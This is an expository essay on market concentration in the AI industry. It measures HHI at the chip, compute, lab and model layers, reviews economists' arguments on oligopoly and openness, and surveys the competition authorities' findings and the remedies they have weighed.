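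The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The authorities raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and lowered it back to 1,800 in 2023, so many older studies use the higher threshold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the 2023 guidelines with the Justice Department, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has since confirmed that they remain in effect.

Under Cournot competition, the sales-weighted average gross margin equals the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%). The three labs in the earlier pricing example charged $3.25 and sold 6.75 units. Their HHI is 3,333 and the elasticity is 0.48, which gives a margin of 69%, the same as before. But three labs with identical models and plenty of capacity also have an HHI of 3,333, and they earn no margin. A high HHI therefore shows that there are few firms, but an analyst needs evidence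 on prices and costs to show that they earn high margins.

### Concentration at each layer

| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest firm | Four-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Revenue, April to June 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | 88% | about 5,350 |
| AI chips | Computing power sold up to the end of 2025 | Nvidia, 65% to 71% | at least 97% | 4,700 to 5,500 |
| AI compute, by owner | Computing power, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 66% | about 1,300 |
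| AI compute for rent | Computing power, end of 2025 | Microsoft, 25% to 33% | 70% to 92% | 1,400 to 2,400 |
| Five leading labs | Computing power they use, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | 90% | about 2,200 |
| Access to models | Estimated market shares, early 2026 | OpenAI, 34% | 81% | 2,086 |

The manufacturing figures come from the market research firm TrendForce. Its *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that the ten largest foundries, which make chips that other companies design, took in a record of almost $53.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高，台积电以72.5%市占率居首，中芯国际排名第三* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5%, followed by Samsung at 5.9%, SMIC at 5.4%, UMC at 3.9% and GlobalFoundries at 3.2%. TSMC's share alone accounts for 5,256 of the HHI's 5,350 points.

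These shares include chips for televisions, PCs and power supplies, which several foundries compete to make. TSMC makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a market limited to those chips would be close to a monopoly.

The row for AI chips is a rough calculation from several of Epoch AI's estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million were Google's TPUs. Amazon owned 2.5 million, perhaps half of them its own designs. Chinese companies owned about 1 million. Nvidia's official sales account for about 400,000 of those, which leaves about 600,000 for Huawei. Subtracting Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips from the total leaves 71% for Nvidia and AMD together. If AMD's share was between zero and 6%, Nvidia's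 was between 65% and 71%.

Google and Amazon have mostly used their TPUs and other in-house chips internally or rented them out, so a company that wanted to buy chips had fewer choices. Excluding these chips raises Nvidia's share to between 88% and 96%, and the HHI to between 7,800 and 9,200. The case for excluding TPUs is weakening, because Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

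Showing that fast memory is concentrated doesn't require detailed market shares, because three firms make nearly all of it. If three firms split 95% of a market evenly, its HHI is about 3,000, and any uneven split gives a higher figure.

The same reasoning gives a minimum HHI for ownership of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%, which leaves 46% for the other four. The sum of those four squared shares is smallest if each company owned 11.5%, so the HHI is at least 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150.

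Fuller figures don't raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index much. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates as just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. With Google's 5 million, these give about 1,240 points, and smaller owners bring the total to about 1,300, well short of the highly concentrated range.

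Some of these figures are close to the legal limits for mergers. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.3% of the total. If Google bought it, the HHI would rise by about 215 points to roughly 1,500, and Google's share would be 29.3%. Neither presumption of illegality would apply, but if Google's true share were 26% instead of 25%, the one based on market share would.

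For cloud computing, the relevant compute is what other companies can rent. Meta rents out none, and Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Counting half of Google's chips and all of Microsoft's, Amazon's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's gives an HHI of about 2,400. About 3.3 million more H100-equivalents belong to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately. If dozens of small firms rented all of those out, the HHI would fall to about 1,400. Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their chips themselves, so the leaders' true shares are somewhat lower than in either estimate.

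Data-centre capacity as a whole is far less concentrated. The Synergy Research Group found that hyperscale operators had 48% of the world's capacity and forecast that they would have 67% by 2031. The share on companies' own premises had fallen from 56% in 2018 to 32%. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300*, which also uses Synergy's data, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own more than half of all data-centre capacity. That figure must refer to hyperscale capacity only, because all hyperscalers together have just 48% of the total. If the three companies split half of hyperscale capacity equally, they contribute about 830 points to the HHI for hyperscale capacity, but only about 190 to the HHI for all data centres.

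### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses chip companies' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, and then estimates how many each owner has.

Nvidia's chips are the largest part and the hardest to measure. Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies, usually about half, but doesn't break the figure down by company. Epoch AI takes the breakdown from analysts, who put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total revenue at about 19%. Data centres brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft accounted for about 21% of data-centre sales.

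Epoch AI then checks these shares against each buyer's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that had still been true in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the estimate to about 13%. It also adjusts for hyperscalers' discounts. They pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies, so each dollar they spend buys 3% to 6% more chips than the average dollar.

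Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. For the Colossus sites, it uses the capacity of the buildings. For CoreWeave, it uses company filings, which show that CoreWeave added 197,000 processors and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per processor. That ratio helps convert CoreWeave's later power figures into chip counts. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to a single Chinese category.

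Epoch AI measures the uncertainty by running the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. Its 90% range for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Varying only that figure moves Google's overall share between about 21% and 27%, and its contribution to the HHI between about 460 and 720 points. Revisions have been of similar size. Epoch AI first estimated that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute had risen from about 60% at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds, then revised those figures to 63% and 71%. Both versions show a rise of six to eight points, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

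The dataset also has gaps. Epoch AI separately estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. At the upper end, Chinese companies would own about 13% of the world's AI compute instead of 5%. The H100-equivalent also leaves out memory, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. Market shares for chips used to serve models could be quite different.

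Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no share of the market, although they are among the largest users.

### Drawing the boundary of the market

Chip use shows most clearly how much the market boundary matters. By the December 2025 estimates given earlier, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. If these five labs are the whole market, their shares are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, and the HHI is about 2,200.

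If the market is all the AI compute in operation, which Epoch AI puts at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, the five labs' shares fall. With 16 million, they fall to between 4% and 11%, and the labs together add about 325 points to the HHI. With 12 million, the labs add about 580.

The first result follows largely from the decision to count five firms. Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000, and any inequality raises it, so a market of five is always above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. If many smaller labs together used another 700,000 H100-equivalents, the HHI would drop below that threshold. Chinese companies alone owned about a million H100-equivalents and rented more abroad.

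Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether a single owner of all the products in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would leave, the market is too narrow and should include the products they would switch to. Suppose frontier labs earn a gross margin of 60%. A 5% price rise increases their margin from 60 to 65 cents on each unit that used to sell for a dollar, so they break even if they lose 5 ÷ 65, or 7.7%, of their sales. If they would lose less than that to open-weight models, frontier models are a separate market.

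The OpenRouter figures for October are some evidence for this. Customers there could switch easily, yet most of their money went to the much more expensive closed models. The figures aren't conclusive, because they describe the average customer and the test concerns those close to switching. Narayanan and Kapur, who think open-weight models already restrain the labs' prices, would expect more than 7.7% to leave.

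The unit of measurement matters as much as the boundary. On OpenRouter, closed models had about 30% of tokens and 72% of spending. If each closed lab has the same share of that group by either measure, the labs contribute almost six times as many HHI points by spending as by tokens ((72 ÷ 30)²). Spending is usually the better unit for questions about profit. Tokens are better for questions about who depends on whom, though a token from a small model and one from Claude Fable are hardly the same product.

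Measured by revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI alone make the market for models highly concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. All other sellers of models would need about $19 billion between them to bring those two firms' contribution to the HHI below 1,800, the threshold for high concentration. That seems unlikely, although Google's Gemini sales are hard to separate from those of its other products.

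Counting users is the worst way to measure concentration among assistants, because many people use more than one. Suppose everyone has accounts with the same two assistants but spends 95% of their time on the first. Counting accounts gives each assistant half the market, for an HHI of 5,000, while counting time gives an HHI of 9,050. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025 show its reach, but calculating its market share would also require data on how much people use each assistant.

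### Has the market for models become less concentrated?

Du, whose estimates of training costs appeared earlier, reports that concentration in the market for language models has fallen sharply.

| Start of | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

The HHI fell by 54% in three years. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, the four-firm share dropped from about 95% to 81%, and DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

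The difficulty is that Du had no sales volumes and, as Du acknowledges, had to base the shares on proxies. The paper's three sources are a list of prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, Epoch AI's records of model size and training cost, and 62 past prices that Du collected by hand.

The published figures are consistent with each other. If OpenAI had 34%, DeepSeek 13% and two other firms 17% each, those four contribute about 1,900 points. The remaining 180 or so must come from the other 19% of the market, which is possible if one or two firms hold most of it.

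The shares fit revenue badly, though. If DeepSeek had 13% of revenue and OpenAI had 34%, DeepSeek's sales would have been 38% of OpenAI's. OpenAI was taking in more than $1 billion a month by mid-2025, so DeepSeek would have needed at least $4.6 billion a year. Even its theoretical maximum in February 2025 was only about $205 million a year. The shares may be a reasonable guide to usage, but they can't be revenue shares unless DeepSeek's revenue grew more than twentyfold in a year.

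Du describes the market in 2025 and 2026 as "moderately concentrated", but that label relies on the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. The guidelines in force when the paper came out in March 2026 set it at 1,800, and every figure in the table is above that. If the HHI kept falling at the past year's pace of about 200 points, it would not drop below 1,800 until the middle of 2027.

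This matters because the paper concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. A decline in concentration is believable, since OpenAI had few serious rivals in early 2023 and has several now. But most of the decline came in the first two years, when rivals were entering a new market, and the 2026 revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the market is still highly concentrated by that measure.

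### What the index leaves out

The HHI treats firms as independent, but many AI firms are not. Google has invested in Anthropic, rents it TPUs and competes with it through Gemini. Economists can adjust the index for a stake that carries no control by adding the product of the stake and the two firms' market shares. If Google owned 15% of Anthropic, this would add 0.15 × 25.8 × 19.4, or 75 points, to the HHI for the five labs. A full merger of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would add about 1,000.

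The adjustment accounts only for a company's weaker incentive to take customers from a rival it partly owns. Suppliers can also distort market shares by investing in their customers. Suppose a cloud company has $100 billion of sales in a $400 billion market, then invests $20 billion in a lab that spends all of it on the company's servers. Its share rises from 25% to 28.6%, and its contribution to the HHI from 625 to 816, although the added sales were paid for with its own money.

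Measuring each layer separately also fails to show when one firm works in several. Google designs about a fifth of the world's AI compute, owns a quarter of it, rents much of that to other labs and runs one of the five leading labs itself. Such a supplier could hurt a rival without changing any market share in the short run. Anthropic's compute bill was about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, so a 10% rise in its suppliers' prices would have cost it about $1 billion, more than its operating loss of $567 million. Working in several layers can also increase competition, since Nvidia's share of AI chips would be much higher if Google had never designed its own.

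An HHI measures concentration on a single date, and shares in AI change unusually fast. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it triples again in 2026, two-thirds of the compute at the end of the year will be new, and Google's share would fall from 25% to about 8% if it bought none of it. But Google is adding chips quickly. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is equal to half of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

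The index can also change little when the market leader changes. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's grew about twelvefold. Counting only those two companies, OpenAI's share fell from about 71% to 37%, but the HHI fell only from about 5,900 to 5,300. The two labs count cloud sales differently, so the exact shares are uncertain, but that difference is too small to explain the reversal. An investor who bought OpenAI's shares because the market was concentrated would have been right that it would stay concentrated but wrong about which company would lead it.

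## What economists and competition authorities make of the concentration

Economists disagree about whether a few firms will keep most of the AI market and whether customers would be better off if those firms lost it. Competition authorities have had to decide where to intervene while the debate continues.

### The case that AI ends up with a few firms

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) worry that the market for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) will develop as digital platforms did in the early 2000s. Rivals followed the pioneers and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. Economies of scale push AI in the same direction, as do economies of scope, because a single model can edit prose, plan holidays and check code, which spreads its training cost over many industries.

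In Korinek and Vipra's main mechanism, the market can support fewer labs each year, and eventually perhaps only one, if the cost of a frontier model rises faster than the market for it. They left open which would rise faster, but the 2026 accounts suggest that the market has so far. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly 5.5 times as much as a year earlier, while training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year. In the simple entry model used earlier, where the number of firms is √(S/F), that leaves room for about 25% more labs (√(5.5/3.5) = 1.25). The pressure towards monopoly therefore eased over that year, but it will return if revenue grows more slowly than training costs.

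Much of the evidence in Korinek and Vipra's paper pointed away from monopoly. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of the same amount of output by 92%. Prices barely covered the cost of serving the models, much as in Bertrand's model of price competition. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

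Some of that evidence is now out of date. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its compute bill, so Bertrand's result does not hold for at least one lab. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has fallen behind and rents chips to Anthropic. No lab outside Korinek and Vipra's top four of 2024 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic) has joined the leaders since, although Chinese labs follow within months. But OpenAI has not kept its early lead. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was outselling OpenAI. Korinek and Vipra also thought that a lab with better models might use them to build the next ones and pull away. METR found such a speed-up at Anthropic, but OpenAI reports faster research too, and neither has pulled away yet.

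Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, reach a similar forecast using a 1986 framework by the economist David Teece, who asked why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. He argued that profit depends on whether the inventor can stop others from using the knowledge, and on who controls the other things needed to sell the product (complementary assets). The main patents on synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, for example, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

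Azoulay and colleagues expect complementary assets, rather than patents and secrecy, to protect the leaders in AI. The assets they list are computing infrastructure, the ability to serve models, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and data from users. Their best evidence is the leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models that startups and academics introduced were built on LLaMA or its direct descendants, yet customers still adopted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

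The forecast has held up for only some of these assets. Other hosts copied DeepSeek's serving methods within about two months, and the evidence that user data protect a leader is thin. Compute fits the theory much better. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, for both research and serving, were about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and much of that money went to companies that compete with it. Azoulay and colleagues thought today's incumbents were the most likely winners. Anthropic, founded in 2021, leads in revenue instead, but it pays the incumbents a large share of what it earns.

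They also thought a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, could prevent an oligopoly by giving away good models to weaken its rivals. They correctly doubted that Meta would keep doing this. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) reports that Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Chinese companies have largely taken over the role of giving away good models. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

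### The case that the market stays open

Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, argue that foundation models do not form a single market. Feedback and revenue from users improve a model for the general public, such as the one behind ChatGPT, so they expected large firms to dominate there, at least at first. A model for one industry gains less from its users, because what it learns from judges, for example, does not help it advise a maker of sports equipment. A personal model, tuned to one person's files, gains least from other people's use, so they expected competition there to stay intense.

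Even for the general public, they expected the advantage to flatten, because data from the ten-millionth user improves a model less than data from the first. Smaller firms could then reach similar quality. They cited methods that get more from less data, such as LoRA, but did not measure how fast the returns fall. Later studies of search engines and sales forecasts support their expectation that the advantage flattens.

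Schrepel and Pentland's division of the market into general and specialized models has held up less well. They expected models built for particular industries and individuals to soon draw investment away from general ones. Instead, businesses mostly buy the same general models as everyone else and add their own files and instructions. The leader also changed in the general market, where they had feared a snowball effect.

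The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In the abstract of a later talk, CWI's *The competitive battleground between foundation models*, Schrepel expects the field to shrink to a couple of models. He advises regulators to aim for lively competition within an oligopoly, since a market of many small firms is unattainable.

Other researchers put more weight on open models. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* says they substantially lower barriers to entry, because developers can build applications on them at minimal cost. But Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and bring in about 4% of the revenue. Closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work ((96 ÷ 67) ÷ (4 ÷ 33)). Open models make it much easier to start an application company, and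 they limit what closed labs can charge for simple tasks. They do not yet pay for a fourth or fifth frontier lab, unless its owner earns money some other way, as Alibaba does by hosting its models.

Competition can also spread from one layer to another. An essay in the Network Law Review points out that chatbots revived competition in web search, which had long seemed settled, and that the established firms responded by improving their own models and funding other companies' models. Google, for example, has developed Gemini and invested in Anthropic.

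### What the authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing foundation models in May 2023. By April 2024 it had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large companies. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* warns that firms controlling chips, data or other inputs might restrict access to them, that firms already dominant in consumer or business software might steer customers to their own models, and that partnerships might extend the power of both kinds of firm. The CMA thought the model market might also become winner-takes-all, but it worried more about the links between inputs, models and software. *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, by Cowen, Yakhno and Russell, criticised the CMA's first report, published in 2023, as too indecisive about the risk of monopoly.

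The US FTC had better evidence because it could compel companies to answer. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff reported a year later. The cloud companies had received large rights to the labs' equity or revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to exclude rivals. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, dissented in part.

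Later events have supported some of these concerns more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic each now rent from several companies, so the partnerships have not tied them to a single supplier. But Anthropic cannot easily leave its long contracts, and its warning to investors about its suppliers matches the FTC staff's third concern.

The CMA's cloud decision of July 2025 went further than either review. It concluded that competition was "not working well" and recommended further investigations of Amazon and Microsoft, as DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA* reported. The CMA relied on evidence that each company had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers changed supplier in a year. That evidence is strong for banks and retailers whose databases are hard to move, but weaker for AI labs, which spread new work over several clouds.

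The European Commission has also examined the markets around AI models. Its 2024 analysis of generative AI, which followed a public call for contributions, covered key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026). In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets special rules for the largest platforms.

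Merger law has fit these partnerships poorly because they usually aren't takeovers. In March 2025 the CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after finding that Microsoft had not gained control of the lab.

The most important UK step of 2026 was the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) in October, which would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. That status lets the CMA set rules for a firm with entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA cited barriers to switching and was looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot, according to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026). The CMA took comments until 13 November and published the outcome of the consultation on 2 December.

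*The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the consultancy Fideres, suggests that the CMA was more alert to AI before it got new, "business-friendly" leadership. The Microsoft proposal makes that doubtful. The CMA has shifted its attention from the companies that build models to Microsoft, which can put a model in front of office workers who never chose it.

### Shares, entry and the whole chain

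Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. An authority that looked only at market shares in 2023 would have seen one dominant supplier. One that looked at entry a year later would have seen that 16 labs had surpassed GPT-4, and might have ended its inquiry. Neither would have foreseen that a few firms would keep most of the revenue but change places. Entry is the better guide to the future, provided that it means winning customers and covering costs. xAI ranked high in 2024 without doing either.

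The choice of layer matters just as much. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the market for training data from the markets for input data, which a model needs when it is used, and for the model's predictions. According to Korinek and Vipra, Gans thinks training data mainly affects who can enter, while input data affects the cost and quality of products already on sale. If so, a regulator worried about whether new labs can enter should look at copyright licences, and one worried about medical or legal tools should look at who controls patients' records or court decisions.

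Others object to taking the layers one at a time. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* is mainly about the risk that firms extend their power from one layer to the next. Marciniak argues that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so a choice of models can hide a lack of choice in the layers below. OpenAI and Anthropic do share suppliers, but nearly every AI company would fail a test based on dependence alone, because TSMC makes almost all the leading chips. An authority still has to show which supplier could raise prices or refuse service, and what its customers could do about it.

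People who agree that a market is concentrated may still disagree about whether that is bad. In the earlier pricing example, where labs compete by choosing quantities, if training a model costs each lab $4, three labs can cover that cost but a fourth could not.

| Labs | Price | Customers' gain | Labs' profit after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $10.1 | $16.3 | $26.4 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $18.0 | $10.0 | $28.0 |
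| 3 | $3.25 | $22.8 | $3.2 | $26.0 |

The customers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Customers do best with three labs, but total income is highest with two, because the third lab mostly repeats training that the others already did. An economist who cares about total income could therefore defend a more concentrated market than an economist who cares about customers.

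The example ignores quality, which probably matters more. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place, so rivalry seems to speed up improvement. Azoulay and colleagues point to research suggesting an inverted U, in which firms innovate most at a moderate level of competition, because too little gives them no reason to hurry and too much keeps them from earning back what they spend. Nobody has established where AI labs fall on that curve, though their spending in 2026 suggests they don't feel safe from competitors.

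### When openness and subsidies backfire

Xu and colleagues use a formal model to study the effects of a government requiring an AI lab to be more open. An established lab sells its AI model to an application company, which adapts it for its users, and a new lab later offers a competing one. Openness means publishing tools and information that make adaptation cheaper, which also makes the new lab's model easier to adopt. But the application company gains experience with the first lab's model, which gives it a reason to stay with that lab.

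When that experience is very valuable, the first lab charges a low fee and is only partly open, so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes hard to poach. A rule that forces the lab to be fully open can make it give up on keeping the customer and charge a high fee while it still can. Suppose the application company earns $10 per unit of use before paying the lab, and the amount of adaptation it does equals its margin divided by a cost index. With a fee of $2 and an index of 4, it does 2 units of adaptation. If the rule lowers the index to 3 but the fee rises to $6, it does about 1.3. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap when this early loss exceeds the later benefit of easier switching.

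A subsidy can fail for the same reason. In some cases the lab raises its fee by more than the subsidy in response, and becomes less open. If the government pays $2 per unit and the fee rises from $2 to $5, the application company pays $3 instead of $2. A merger between the lab and the application company can raise welfare if experience with the model matters a lot, because it removes the fee between them. If experience matters little, the merger can do harm by committing the company to a model that may be worse than a rival's.

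The trap can disappear if the application company can carry its experience over to another AI model. Whether it can is an empirical question, and most evidence on switching suggests companies move between models from the same supplier far more readily than between suppliers. The economic model's result also assumes full openness, which is much more than current law requires. Disclosure rules in the EU and California call for documentation, so the result is a warning about going much further than those rules.

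Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study two application companies that pay the same lab to fine-tune its model on their data. Policies that make the two compete harder on price help consumers only when compute or data preparation costs are high. Lower prices give the companies less reason to improve their products, and when these costs are low, consumers lose more from that than they save on price. Compute subsidies help only when these costs are low. Policies that make the companies compete on quality, such as rules against false claims about AI products, always help in the paper's economic model.

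Chip rents rose in 2026 while the compute needed for a given result fell, so it is hard to say whether a government should now prefer price competition or subsidies. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its results on market data, but they still give reason to doubt that every rule called pro-competitive will help customers.

### The remedies and the objections to them

**Access to compute.** Azoulay and colleagues suggest that public research funders buy computing and training systems in bulk from the leading firms and share them among universities and startups. They cite a deal that the US National Institutes of Health led in the late 1990s, which gave academics access to genetically modified mice through a simple licence. The obvious weakness is the size of public budgets. Qian and colleagues cite Beijing's city government, which committed 100 million yuan (about $14 million)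 a year to computing subsidies. That is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, enough to help application companies but not to create a new frontier lab.

Korinek and Vipra mention a stronger version, in which labs must serve all similar customers on the same terms, as electricity companies do in the United States. This would stop a lab from favouring its own applications. It would not add capacity during a shortage, so someone would still have to decide which customers wait.

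Schrepel and Pentland would instead exempt joint research by open developers even if the partners hold more than 25% of the market, the EU's usual limit for such exemptions. Their exemption would also cover "open access" companies, which let outsiders use a model without publishing it. They name OpenAI as one, so a rule meant to help challengers could protect a market leader.

Interoperability standards would let a business replace one model with another without rewriting its software. *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (Telecompaper, 2026) reports that the CMA is considering a similar measure, which would make it easier for other developers to connect their products to Microsoft's. Switching the connection is already easy for models sold through an interface. Moving stored instructions, routines and staff habits is harder, and a technical standard covers these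 only partly. Schrepel and Pentland would not require firms to share data or make it portable, because they think better methods matter more than large datasets. They would rather guarantee rivals access to users. Korinek and Vipra add that sharing data can conflict with privacy law. In Xu and colleagues' model, however, portable experience removes the trap, so interoperability may be more valuable when governments also demand openness.

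**Limits on exclusive deals.** Schrepel and Pentland would concentrate enforcement on exclusivity, tying and discrimination, because these practices keep rivals from reaching users and gaining the feedback and revenue that users bring. Exclusivity can also involve investors, as when OpenAI asked those in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals. The objection to limiting such deals is that commitments also finance capacity, since a cloud company will hesitate to build a data centre for one lab if the lab can leave the day it opens. It seems sensible to allow promises to buy a certain amount, which leave both sides free to deal with others, but not promises to avoid dealing with rivals. The US court in the Google search case made a similar distinction when it barred exclusive deals but allowed payments for default placement.

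**Separation.** Authorities could stop a company from owning both a cloud and a lab, or from passing data between them. Korinek and Vipra discuss the milder option, "silos" that keep a cloud company from using its customers' data to build its own models. This would address the fear that Anthropic expressed about its suppliers. Full separation can raise prices, a problem economists call double marginalisation. In the pricing example, a monopolist that owns both the cloud and the lab charges $5.50. If two monopolists own them, the cloud charges the lab $5.50, the lab adds its own margin, and customers pay $7.75. The problem shrinks as competition at either layer increases, so the case for separation is strongest where the integrated firm already has rivals.

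Every remedy also depends on enforcement. Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' orders, so the CMA must insist on commitments it can enforce quickly. Acting quickly is especially hard when a deal does not look like a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a competing lab, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra note that undoing a deal cannot return business secrets that have already changed hands.
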